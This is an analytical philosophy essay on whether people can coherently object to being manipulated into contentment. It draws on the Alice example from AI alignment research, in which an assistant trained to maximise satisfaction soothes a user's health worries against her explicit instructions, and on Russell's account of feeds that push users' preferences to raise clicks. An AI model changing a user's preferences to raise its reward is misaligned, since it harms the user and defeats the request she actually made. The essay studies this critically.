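# Being Happily Manipulated: Whether People Can Object to It, and What That Means for AI Systems That Change Preferences

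## What does it mean to object to being manipulated into contentment?

Someone is *happily manipulated* when another party has manipulated them into wanting different things and they are content with the result. The phrase comes from research on artificial intelligence, where researchers worry that a system built to satisfy people could do so by changing what they want. The philosophical puzzle is that many people, asked in advance, reject this outcome while granting that they would be happy in it, and it is not obvious what they are objecting to.

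Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. So it soothes her. Her worries fade, and she routinely eats badly without guilt. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses the influence. They also suppose that Alice, when she made the original request, would have found this outcome horrifying and called the assistant's behaviour manipulative.

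The same paper has a milder version of the story, in which Alice asks for fast food some time after swearing off it, without anyone having manipulated her. The assistant still faces a hard choice between her two requests, but it did not produce the preference it is deciding whether to satisfy, whereas in the soothing version it did.

We can ask Alice about what happened in three ways. Her feeling is how she feels once it is over, and she feels fine. Her later verdict is what she thinks after we explain what the assistant did, and she approves. Her advance verdict is what she would say if we described the whole sequence to her beforehand, including her contentment, and asked whether she wanted it. She would say no.

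A person's feelings, advance verdict and later verdict can conflict in more than one way. A recruit may hate every week of training and be glad that someone pushed him into it. A car buyer may enjoy the car but be furious on learning how the salesman planted the wish for it. Alice's feelings and later verdict agree, but they conflict with her advance verdict. Her case is awkward because she never complains after the change.

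To object to being manipulated into contentment is to give the advance verdict. This is an odd objection, because Alice can concede every fact about how she will feel, including that she will be content, and still say no. She objects at a time when nobody is manipulating her, though she is not free of influence. Her wish to eat well came from somewhere, perhaps a diagnosis or a frightening doctor. But the influence she is judging has not yet worked on her, whereas the later verdict comes from the mind that the soothing produced. This difference may not give the advance verdict any more authority.

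### Preferences and standpoints

A *preference* is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". This separates preferring from desiring, since a desire can have a single object. Alice may desire a burger on Monday while preferring a salad to it. People can also prefer one career to another, or one whole life to another, and two lives may differ partly in what the person would want while living them. The advance verdict is a preference between lives of this kind. Alice ranks a life in which she goes on worrying and eats well above one in which she stops caring.

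Alice does the ranking from a particular frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues use *cognitive state* (θ) to mean everything in a person that affects how they evaluate things at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A *standpoint* is the cognitive state from which someone makes an evaluation, and it can differ from the state they are evaluating. Alice is anxious and health-minded when she evaluates a period of her life in which she would be neither. People often do this, for example when they hand over their car keys before they start drinking.

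A cognitive state includes beliefs, and the example leaves open whether the soothing changed Alice's beliefs or what she ultimately wants. Suppose the assistant calmed her by telling her, falsely, that fast food would do her no harm. Then what she ultimately wants may not have changed, and correcting the falsehood might bring back her old choices. Carroll and colleagues themselves find it strange to count a pure change of belief as a change in what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of preference-based approaches to AI, draws a similar distinction. It treats aiming at what people would want if better informed as a partial solution, one that doesn't address genuine changes of value. The hard case is therefore the one in which Alice has no false belief. She knows the risks as well as she ever did, but they no longer bother her. Objecting to this change requires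 a special theory, which objecting to a lie does not.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, or *meta-preferences*. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. Franklin and colleagues distinguish wanting to have certain preferences from caring about how one's preferences form, and call the latter preference-change preferences. "Meta-preference" can cover both, but the two can diverge. Alice might be glad to become someone who worries less about her health, but still object to an assistant causing that change without her knowledge.

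So her advance verdict is ambiguous. She may object to becoming a person who no longer minds, in which case no method of getting her there would be acceptable. Or she may object only to the method, and an honest conversation with the same result would be fine. Most people who reject Alice's outcome probably object to both to some degree, and arguments that answer one objection often don't answer the other.

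Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This seems right, and it means that even if Alice objected and her objection makes sense, we don't yet know what the assistant should have done. A great deal of relief from worry might reasonably outweigh a mild distaste for being influenced.

### Would it be bad for her?

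*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value. Giving money away may be morally good, for example, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. The distinction matters for Alice because her objection need not be about her welfare. She may think the soothed life would be worse for her, or she may concede that it would be no worse and still hold that the assistant would have wronged her.

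Two theories of welfare matter most for cases like Alice's. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so her contentment adds to her welfare however it arose, and bad health reduces it only through the pain it causes or the pleasure it prevents. Desire theories hold that welfare is actually getting what one wants, not merely seeming to. Because Alice wants different things at different times, a desire theory doesn't determine how well off she is until someone specifies which of her desires count.

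Neither theory easily supports the advance verdict. Alice's case also differs from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user pleasant illusions for life, because her meals are real and she gets what she now wants.

### Manipulation, roughly

Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. The assistant would be coercing Alice if it locked the kitchen and left her only burgers, and persuading her if it showed her good evidence that her diet mattered less than she feared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that fall somewhere between the two, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, and making people doubt their own judgement. Another is to induce an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is, and the soothing of Alice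 looks most like that.

This works as a provisional definition. Philosophers disagree about whether trickery, pressure or bypassing reason is essential to manipulation, and some doubt that any definition will fit all the cases. It is also far from clear that every influence between coercion and persuasion counts as manipulation.

Here, "manipulation" covers influence on an everyday scale. In debates about free will, it usually means reprogramming most or all of a person's mind by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. Those cases may be a poor guide to Alice's, in which she loses only one worry, because they raise a separate doubt about whether the same person is still there to be content.

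The word "manipulated" can also bias people's answers. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, to say that someone manipulated a person is commonly to criticise them, so asking people whether they would mind being happily manipulated already implies that something is wrong. A fairer test would describe what happens to Alice step by step without using the word. Whether people still objected in advance would show whether they were responding to something in the case or only to the label.

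### What a reward function is

A *reward function* is the numerical measure of success that developers give an AI system to maximise. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the general approach, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the standard model of AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, based on the situation s, the action a and the situation that follows. Training then adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards the highest expected total, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]. In a game, the number can be the score. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers estimate one from human feedback. They show people alternative answers from the system and ask which is better, fit a second model to those judgements so that it can score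 answers, and train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

Such scores measure something looser than the word "preference" suggests. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, in a given cognitive state, as whatever the best available learning technique would output about how that person currently evaluates things. Existing techniques capture much besides considered preferences. They may infer from clicks that people prefer clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose.

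An estimate made after the assistant had soothed Alice would register her approval but not how it came about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a general version of this complaint: if the only test is whether expressed preferences are satisfied, an AI system that respects people's agency can look the same as one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. Ratings collected afterwards can capture how Alice feels and perhaps her later verdict, but they will not include her advance verdict unless someone asked her before the assistant began.

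### How the question reached AI research

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the problem to a wide audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). His example in the opening chapter is the software that selects what people see on social media, which is typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the software can achieve a higher click-through by changing users' preferences to be more predictable than by showing users what they already like, because it is easier to pick items that a predictable person will click on. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so pushing users towards such views can increase click-through.

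The book says this has already happened and that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. That is a strong claim to base on an example, and the passage provides a mechanism more than a measurement. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

Russell's users also differ from Alice in that they need to be predictable but need not be happy. A person whom a feed has made angrier and more extreme may click reliably and still be miserable. One can then make the ordinary objection that the software has made them worse off, which only a system that aims at satisfaction itself would rule out.

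Russell's book proposes machines whose objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Franklin and colleagues replied that any such attempt is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. They called for a new field, "preference science", to study how that happens and which changes are permissible.

Two years later Russell co-wrote the paper that introduced Alice. Most of it develops a formal model in which what a person wants can change and an AI can influence the change. The phrase "happily manipulated" appears in an appendix, in reply to a sceptic who asks why we shouldn't treat a person's changing outlook as one more fact about the situation and use a single reward function that takes it into account. The most natural way to do that is to score each moment by the outlook the person has at that moment. Alice's contented months would then score well,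 because they would be scored by the outlook she has while contented. Carroll and colleagues answer that people also have preferences about times when their outlook will be different, and that these may be quite important. Their example is someone who is not currently being manipulated and takes a negative view of a scenario in which they are happily manipulated.

This is surely correct as an observation about people, but it may not answer the sceptic. The sceptic can accept that Alice has such a preference and still think it confused, because she is objecting, on her own behalf, to a life she agrees she would enjoy and endorse.

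## Can a person coherently prefer not to be manipulated if it would make them content?

Alice isn't confused in the way the sceptic suggests, because her preferences don't contradict one another. What she wants may still be unwise, or may matter little compared with what she would want later, but those are different objections.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly take the alternatives that a person's preferences rank to be states of the world. What a person wants is part of the state of the world, just as much as what she eats. So the lives that Alice ranks can include her own later preferences.

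Let u_θ(w, θ') be the value that a person judging from state θ gives to a life in which w happens to her and she has preferences θ' while it happens. Much of decision theory leaves out θ', which is harmless as long as people's preferences stay the same.

### An example with numbers

Suppose Alice can stay as she is, in state θ₀, or let the assistant soothe her into state θ₁. For simplicity, we measure her contentment with a life by the score out of ten she would give it while living it.

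| | Present life | Manipulated life |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment while living it | 6 | 9 |
| Value from Alice's present standpoint | 6 | 2 |

The present life gets 6 in both rows because Alice would live it in the same state from which she now judges it. She would rate the manipulated life 9 while living it (u_θ₁(w₁, θ₁) = 9), but she now rates it 2 (u_θ₀(w₁, θ₁) = 2).

Alice's score of 2 for the manipulated life already includes the value she places on being content. Perhaps her present life earns 5 points for good health and 1 for peace of mind, while the manipulated life earns 0 for health and 2 for peace of mind. She has counted the happiness she would gain, but it isn't worth enough to her to make up for the lost health.

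Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, set out the usual requirements on preferences. Asymmetry forbids strictly preferring A to B and also B to A. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Completeness requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Alice's ranking meets all three requirements, as does any ranking based on giving each life a single number. If we add a life in which an honest conversation talks her out of her worries, and she gives it 4, the order is 6, 4, 2, which still meets them. She would break asymmetry if she also preferred the manipulated life now, but the 9 is not a score she gives now.

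The sceptic needs a further principle, that u_θ(w, θ') must always equal u_θ'(w, θ'). This means everyone must value a life with a different outlook exactly as they would if they had that outlook. The principle would turn Alice's 2 into a 9, and we assume it if we score each moment of her life by the outlook she has at that moment. But consistency doesn't require the principle, which is a view about what people should care about, and anyone who would hate to become a contented racist rejects it.

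The sceptic also has to compare the 9 and the 6 on a single scale. Strohmaier and Messerli report a similar objection by the philosopher Isaacs, who argues that we cannot average different people's utilities without extra information about which values on one person's scale match which values on another's. Alice's ranking compares only the 6 and the 2, which come from the same standpoint.

Alice probably knows enough to give the 2. She has presumably had carefree days before, and her main complaint about the soothed life is not how it would feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot put a value on some life-changing outcomes, such as becoming a parent, because they cannot know beforehand what the outcome will be like. Even if this applied to Alice, it would make her ranking incomplete rather than contradictory.

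### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an early formal treatment in "Preference Among Preferences" (1974). His example, as Ji (2025) reports in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. These two preferences don't contradict each other, because the first ranks smoking against abstaining, while the second ranks preferring to smoke against preferring to abstain.

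The smoker is in a harder position than Alice, because he rejects a preference he already has. One might argue that a rational person must prefer the preferences she has. That requirement would be a problem for the smoker, but Alice easily meets it, because she likes caring about her health and rejects a preference she has yet to acquire.

Ji also describes a thought experiment by Sören Halldén. A man faces brain surgery that will leave him unable to distinguish either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice, and the surgeon asks which preference he wants to keep. He obviously keeps his preference for water over gasoline. This choice makes sense, though surely in part because he doesn't want to drink gasoline. Alice's preference is more interesting because she might hold it even if her new tastes did her no physical harm.

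Ji shows that preferences of this general kind can satisfy a full set of axioms. In Ji's model, the value of choosing x from a menu A is v(x) − v(r(A)), where v is the ranking the agent considers ideal and r(A) is a reference option on the menu. If the smoker's ideal ranking gives abstaining 5 and smoking 1, and smoking is the reference, choosing to abstain is worth 4 and choosing to smoke is worth 0. But Ji takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. Alice cares about what she would actually want as well as how she would behave, so the theorem covers only part of her objection.

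The economist David George applied the idea to markets. *Preference Pollution* (George 2001) uses the standard economic definition of efficiency to argue that markets fail to account for people's desires about their own desires, and so make the problem of unwanted desires worse. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George 2001) points out that people have no recognised property rights in their preferences. A company that pollutes a farmer's land may have to compensate him, but a company that gives him an unwanted taste for slot machines owes him nothing, and his bets count as market demand. George concludes that, by people's own judgment, their preferences change too seldom for the better and too often for the worse.

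Unlike this gambler, who objects to his taste for gambling while he has it, Alice would not object to her desires once she had been soothed. Even a market that reflected everyone's current desires about their desires would therefore show no objection from her.

### Ice cream and children

People don't mind some changes in what they want but dread others. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, helps explain why by distinguishing desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. A woman who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it by then, so she loses nothing by staying on the beach if the desire has gone. For a desire without this condition, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and coming to want very much that she succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that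 his desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even if it happens after he has stopped thinking about her.

We can find out whether a person's desire is conditional on their continuing to have it by asking them. Parfit imagines that he has worked and given money for fifty years to save Venice. He says he wants Venice to be saved, and to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops wanting this.

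Someone who wants ice cream tonight would probably say no if asked whether she wants to have it even if she stops wanting it. She wants it because she expects to enjoy it, and Parfit thinks it natural for many desires of this sort to be conditional on our still having them. If she woke up tomorrow with no taste for ice cream, she might find it odd, but she wouldn't feel that anything had failed. A father who is asked whether he wants to look after his children even if he stops caring about them will say yes, and he may find the question upsetting. Making him stop caring does nothing to satisfy the wish he has now, and it is one of the likelier ways to frustrate it. In the notation, a conditional desire affects u_θ(w, θ') only where θ' still contains it, and an unconditional desire affects it for every θ'. A happy life without his children scores badly from the father's current standpoint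 because he isn't looking after them.

Alice's wish to eat well could be of either kind. If she wants to be healthy only so that she can stop worrying, soothing her gives her what she wanted more directly. But she may want to be able to climb the stairs at seventy whether or not she still cares about it by then. Her horror at the outcome suggests that she does want this.

Parfit goes further when a desire rests on a value judgement. He borrows Thomas Nagel's case of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. The young man may be so convinced that these later values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Parfit holds that a rational agent must give priority to the values and ideals he now accepts, and he compares this with belief. A person can honestly say "this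 is true, and I may one day stop believing it", though not "this is true, but I don't believe it". In the same way, Alice can say that her health matters and that she may one day stop thinking so. Parfit doesn't extend this argument to mere tastes.

### Afterwards, nobody objects

Once the soothing has worked, Alice says yes to what she had refused. Her objection can then seem no longer to count and to have been weak from the start.

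People often have preferences about a time when they know they will no longer hold them. Parfit points out that someone who expects no afterlife can still have desires about what happens after his death. These desires can't be conditional on their own persistence, because he believes they will end when he dies. If a preference made sense only when the person would be around later to complain, it would be incoherent to mind dying painlessly in one's sleep. If Alice would not complain after being manipulated, it may be harder to say that she is worse off, but her preference not to be manipulated can be coherent whether or not she is.

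The soothed Alice would also refuse to change back, perhaps as firmly as she once refused the soothing. Judging by θ₁, she might rate her new life 9 and her old anxious life 3. People generally judge the loss of their own standards by those same standards. Both rankings are coherent even though they disagree, just as two voters can disagree without either contradicting himself.

The earlier Alice's refusal to change is not enough reason to side with her, because the later Alice also refuses to change, which would be an equal reason to side with the later one. Anyone who thinks the earlier Alice's judgment has more authority needs a further reason.

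### Is it just attachment to the status quo?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California. In the group with very reliable service, 60.2 percent chose their current combination of reliability and price, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose what they had, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable option. Both groups seemed to prefer what they were used to, and perhaps Alice does too.

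Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this by asking people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would have good ones. Most will say no. They are then claiming that the present level is about the best possible, which would be quite a coincidence. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord say that the burden of proof then shifts to them, though it is often possible to meet it.

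Alice doesn't want to care less about her health, but she may well want to care more, since she asked for help with eating better and a stronger taste for vegetables would make that easier. If so, the test doesn't count against her, because she isn't favoring her current preferences just because they are current.

Suppose instead that she would refuse to let the assistant manipulate her in either direction. She can explain this by saying that she objects to manipulation itself. Bostrom and Ord mainly set aside the possibility that an outcome's value depends on how it came about, so they did not design their test for this objection. Her present preferences also come out best because she is using them to do the judging, though some people will think that this is itself the problem. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord miss a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their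 test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than they suppose.

Even if Alice were biased, she wouldn't be incoherent, since a biased ranking can satisfy every axiom. Bostrom and Ord also allow that liking what one has may not be irrational. In one experiment, students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that these students may just have grown attached to their gifts. Their argument is about ethical judgements of consequences.

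The test is still worth trying on anyone who sympathises with Alice. Suppose an assistant could make a carefree woman anxious and healthy, and she would be glad of it afterwards. Someone who rejects this change as firmly as they reject the soothing may be objecting to manipulation, or may simply favour whichever state came first, and they could find it hard to tell which.

### Preferences all the way up

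Meta-preferences can seem to start a regress. If Alice's wish for a burger counts only when she approves of that wish, her approval may itself need approval, and so on. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people's desire for consistency in their ethics is a preference about their meta-preferences, which would be a third level. Strohmaier and Messerli add that higher-order preferences can change like any others. Using them to settle a dispute between an earlier and a later self may only move the dispute up a level.

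The regress arises only if a preference must be backed by a higher-order one to count, and Alice doesn't have to assume this. θ' stands for her whole later state, including whatever she would then think of her own preferences, and u_θ ranks lives with all of that included, so there is only one ranking, on one level. Ji reports a similar proposal by Bruckner, who would integrate second-order preferences into the analysis of first-order ones. On this approach, Alice's wish not to be soothed is one of the things she wants. That stops the regress, but it also means that meta-preferences don't automatically override her other preferences.

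### Ulysses and the Sirens

Alice would pay ten pounds to prevent the soothing, but if it happened anyway, she would pay ten pounds to keep its effects. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that she ranks the same options differently at different times.

A person is incoherent when attitudes they hold at the same time clash. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) formalises the philosopher John Broome's account of rationality, and lists transitive preferences and consistent beliefs among its examples of being more rational. Alice can meet both standards before the soothing and again afterwards.

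A trader could exploit Alice by getting ten pounds out of her twice, but he would have to change what she wants between the two payments, and he could do the same to anyone whose wants he could change. By contrast, if a person's preferences are circular at a single time, a trader only has to offer her a series of swaps to leave her with what she started with and less money.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he does beg, so his preferences then conflict with his earlier ones, but there was nothing wrong with his preferences when he gave the order. He most wanted to hear the song and live, and the ropes let him do both. Schelling (1996), in *Coping Rationally with Lapses from Rationality*, says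 we can interpret such constraints on one's own future choices as rational attempts to cope with a foreseeable lapse. Alice did much the same thing when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

Alice's case differs from that of Ulysses in two ways. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, argues that if we picture a person as two selves, the earlier self has a good case for restricting the later one only when the later one has clearly lost some ability to act rationally. Ulysses loses that ability while the Sirens are singing, but the soothed Alice keeps it, since she has true beliefs and steady wants. George argues that metapreferences escape this limit because they would let Alice reject a future preference without claiming that her future self would be irrational. Ulysses also returns to his earlier preference once the ship is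 out of earshot, and the soothed Alice never does.

Strohmaier and Messerli give an example closer to hers. Luke expects that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He values his working life and resents this future self, so he saves less money to make sure the older Luke can't have what he wants. Luke is coherent, but he may be treating his older self badly. Whether he is depends on how much say each self should have.

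People's preferences change, and a person who changes her mind hasn't contradicted herself. That is enough to defend Alice. A more drastic response is to deny that a person has to be consistent over a whole life. *Prudence and Perdurance* argues that people extended over a lifetime have largely inconsistent beliefs and desires, so reasons for action belong to short-lived "agent-stages" instead. The two Alices would then be something like two different agents.

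### People who would not object

Imagine a man called Ben whose main wish for himself is to have whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. He would give the manipulated life a 9, or close to it, because he wanted easy contentment. The sceptic's principle, that one should value a life as one would value it from the inside, is roughly true of Ben. He has no objection to being manipulated unless he also cares about how his preferences change.

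Granting Ben's wish may remove it, because the preferences that are easiest to satisfy probably don't include a wish to keep looking for easier ones. His wish is therefore self-undermining, but that doesn't make him less coherent than Alice.

Nagel's young man could become somewhat more like Ben. If he treated his present and future values as mere preferences, under a higher principle of living in whatever style he chooses at the time, he would have some reason to keep open the option of a respectable middle age. Most people are probably a mixture, closer to Ben about ice cream and closer to Alice about their children.

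## Is the contented, manipulated person worse off?

Alice's objection is coherent, but she could still be wrong that the soothed life would be worse for her. People sometimes dread a change that does them good. Whether she is worse off depends on which theory of welfare is right, and philosophers often test such theories with Robert Nozick's experience machine.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank. They choose their experiences for two years at a time, and once connected they don't know a machine is producing what they experience. In 1989 he changed the two years to a lifetime. The lifetime version is a cleaner test, since some people turn down the original offer only because coming out every two years would depress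 them.

The experience machine thought experiment tests whether anything affects a person's welfare apart from how her life feels from the inside. If nothing else does, as hedonists believe, then anyone whose life is only averagely pleasant should connect to the machine. Most people say they wouldn't. Many philosophers infer from this that contact with reality is good for us in itself, and for decades textbooks treated the argument as a refutation of hedonism. But *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the inference works only if nothing else explains people's reluctance better.

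Felipe De Brigard looked for another explanation by reversing the case. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they would like to be unplugged. There were three versions of the question, each given to 24 students. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 13 chose to leave the machine. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 12 did. Of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, only 3 did.

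In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) concludes that people prefer the life they are used to, and that this status quo bias also explains why they refuse Nozick's offer. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) gives much the same explanation and adds aversion to risk. The Monaco result is a problem for Nozick, because half of these students turned down reality even when it came with riches. The prison result shows much less, because almost anyone would rather not be in prison. Unfortunately, the prison result is the one that gets quoted, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its 13 percent figure without mentioning the prison.

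De Brigard didn't ask any of his students Nozick's original question, so he had no direct comparison. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, included it in a survey of four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student answered one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who got Nozick's, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. But about a third of the people who turned the machine down gave reasons that contradicted the thought experiment's assumptions, such as a worry that the machine might not work as promised.

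Weijers then tried to weaken the pull of the status quo with another scenario. A stranger called Boris has already spent half his life connected to a machine, has had most of his enjoyable experiences there, and is now offered a permanent place. When asked what Boris should do, 55 percent of respondents chose the machine. In an earlier run with slightly different wording, 75 of 124 students did. Weijers argues that this is the fairest of the available scenarios and that it provides no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

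Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) changed the technology instead. Only 29 percent of their participants accepted the machine, but 53 percent accepted a pill that would give them the pleasant experiences, and 89 percent accepted a pill that would improve their abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill poses a different question, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is but feels better about it than the facts warrant. That difference makes the result more useful for thinking about Alice, whose assistant did something similar to her. Apparently, about half of people will accept feelings that don't fit their situation if they can still see the world as it is.

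These experiments make hedonism look more defensible than the textbooks suggest. Still, nobody has shown that people care only about pleasure, and close to half chose reality for Boris. "Bias" may also be the wrong word for some of what De Brigard found. His students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine, and someone who would rather keep her friends than be a rich stranger in Monaco isn't obviously making a mistake. Basil Smith criticised the study because of this loss, and Weijers accepts that it may have made the bias look larger than it is.

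### Changing the person instead

The machine gives its user false beliefs, so the example can't settle cases in which the person's beliefs stay true. A man who wants his wife to love him but spends his life in a tank doesn't get what he wants, and a desire theorist can say that this is why he is badly off. The theorist can't give a similar explanation for Alice if she knows what she is eating and what it may do to her.

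*The Desire Machine* describes a device that changes a person's desires to fit the world, rather than the reverse. Surgeons alter a patient's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens, and then send her home. She gets what she wants and enjoys it, so hedonists and desire theorists both seem bound to recommend the operation. But she also becomes lethargic, because she never wants anything to be different. This makes her easy to pity, which may distort our judgement of whether she is worse off.

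The pill in Richard Arneson's (2006) example has no such side effect. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and spends his time on philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly remove these desires and make him want only television, casual sex, mindless work and sectarian sermons. It will also raise his lifetime satisfaction. We can add that he is already happy, that everything he believes will still be true, and that he will never want to change back.

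Call the man Tom. Suppose that his present desires about the rest of his life, most of which involve Sam and his friends, have a total strength of 20. If he refuses the pill, he will keep forming and satisfying desires of this sort, which will add another 40. If he takes it, his present desires will go unsatisfied, which counts as −20, but satisfying his new ones will add 90.

| | Present desires | Later desires | Total |
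|---|---|---|---|
| Tom refuses the pill | +20 | +40 | 60 |
| Tom takes the pill | −20 | +90 | 70 |

A summing theory measures welfare by adding up the strengths of a person's satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of the frustrated ones. On such a theory, Tom is better off with the pill. This result follows from assumptions that each look harmless: it is good for a person to get what he wants, it is better if he wants it more, and it makes no difference whether he wants it already or will come to want it later. Together, they make his wish to grow old with Sam just one item in the total, which enough television can outweigh. If a lead of 10 seems too small to justify leaving Sam, we can make the pill stronger. Hedonism reaches the same result more directly, since Tom will enjoy himself more.

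The arithmetic is also the same if somebody slips the pill into Tom's coffee.

If the pill replaces Tom with someone else, as some people will say it does, then the man watching television is not Tom, and Tom gains nothing. But people fall out of love or lose their faith without anyone thinking that they have ceased to exist, and a weaker pill could remove only Tom's love for Sam. Alice loses even less than that.

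John Rawls (1982) objected to theories with this kind of consequence before Arneson wrote. On such theories, he argued, we would be "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction or loyalty for a more satisfying life. It is hard to see how Tom could love Sam while being ready to give up that love for a taste for sermons if it would satisfy him more. But this is an objection to being a certain sort of person, and it doesn't show that Tom would be worse off if he took the pill. Perhaps he refuses it because he loves Sam, and so misses a life that would have been better for him. People make sacrifices like this for those they love, and we usually accept that they are sacrifices.

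### Parfit's addict

Parfit (1984) describes a case that is harder for summing theories to handle. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will have one available. Neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. Otherwise you will live as you do now, apart from some regret at being an addict.

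If the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the regret a strength of 2, a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the drug makes you better off by 6 every day, or by 2,190 in a year, although nothing in your life has improved. This is a serious problem for such a theory, but not for hedonism, because the drug gives no pleasure.

Parfit's remedy was to judge how well a life goes by the person's *global preferences*, which are about their life as a whole or some large part of it. You would presumably rather live as you do now than as a well-supplied addict, and on a global theory that preference outweighs any number of satisfied cravings. This seems to be the right result for the right reason, since we don't think a life goes well just because it contains many cravings that get satisfied.

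Appealing to global preferences doesn't settle Tom's case, though. Parfit's addict regrets the drug for the rest of his life, so his global preference stays the same, while Tom's changes. Tom might now rate his present life 8 and the television life 3, but rate them 2 and 9 after the pill. We can't use the theory to tell whether the pill harmed him unless we know which ranking counts. Alice's case is similar, since she too ends up preferring the life the assistant gave her.

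### Desires that the story leaves out

Summing theorists may not need a remedy if the desires have been added up wrongly. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, argues that they usually have been, because people in thought experiments have desires that the descriptions leave out. Yu discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's case of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last astronaut test, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. Either way she ends up with one satisfied desire of strength 5, so summing implies that the options are equally good for her. Yet most of us think she should take the test.

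Yu's explanation is that we assume Faith has some ordinary, unstated desires. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is and not have a drug rearrange her mind. She also wants her life to mean something, and reaching a goal she has worked for is more meaningful than dropping it at the last minute. If even one of these desires has a strength of 3, becoming an astronaut is worth 5 + 3 = 8 and taking the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2.

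The pill could also give Faith a counter-desire that makes her glad to have lost her old ambition. If this desire also has a strength of 3, her score with the pill is 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, still below 8. But if it has a strength of 6, the scores are equal. Yu admits this and calls it "an acceptably small bullet to bite", adding that self-respect might still give Faith a reason to take the tests.

Tom very likely has hidden desires too. If they have a strength of 15, refusing the pill is worth 75 and taking it is worth 55, so Yu's approach gives the intuitive answer that he is better off refusing. But the pill leaves Tom pleased with the change, just as the soothing leaves Alice pleased, and once this new approval has a strength of more than 20, he is better off with the pill again. It would be strange if this were the whole explanation of what is bad about manipulation, because the way to avoid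 harming someone would then be to manipulate him more thoroughly.

The approach does seem right about people who lack these desires. Yu mentions a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could come to want vanilla just as much, and get it. Nobody thinks she would lose anything by the change. Ben, who wants whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy, might gain from Tom's pill, and it would be odd to insist that it must harm him.

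### Dorsey on self-interest

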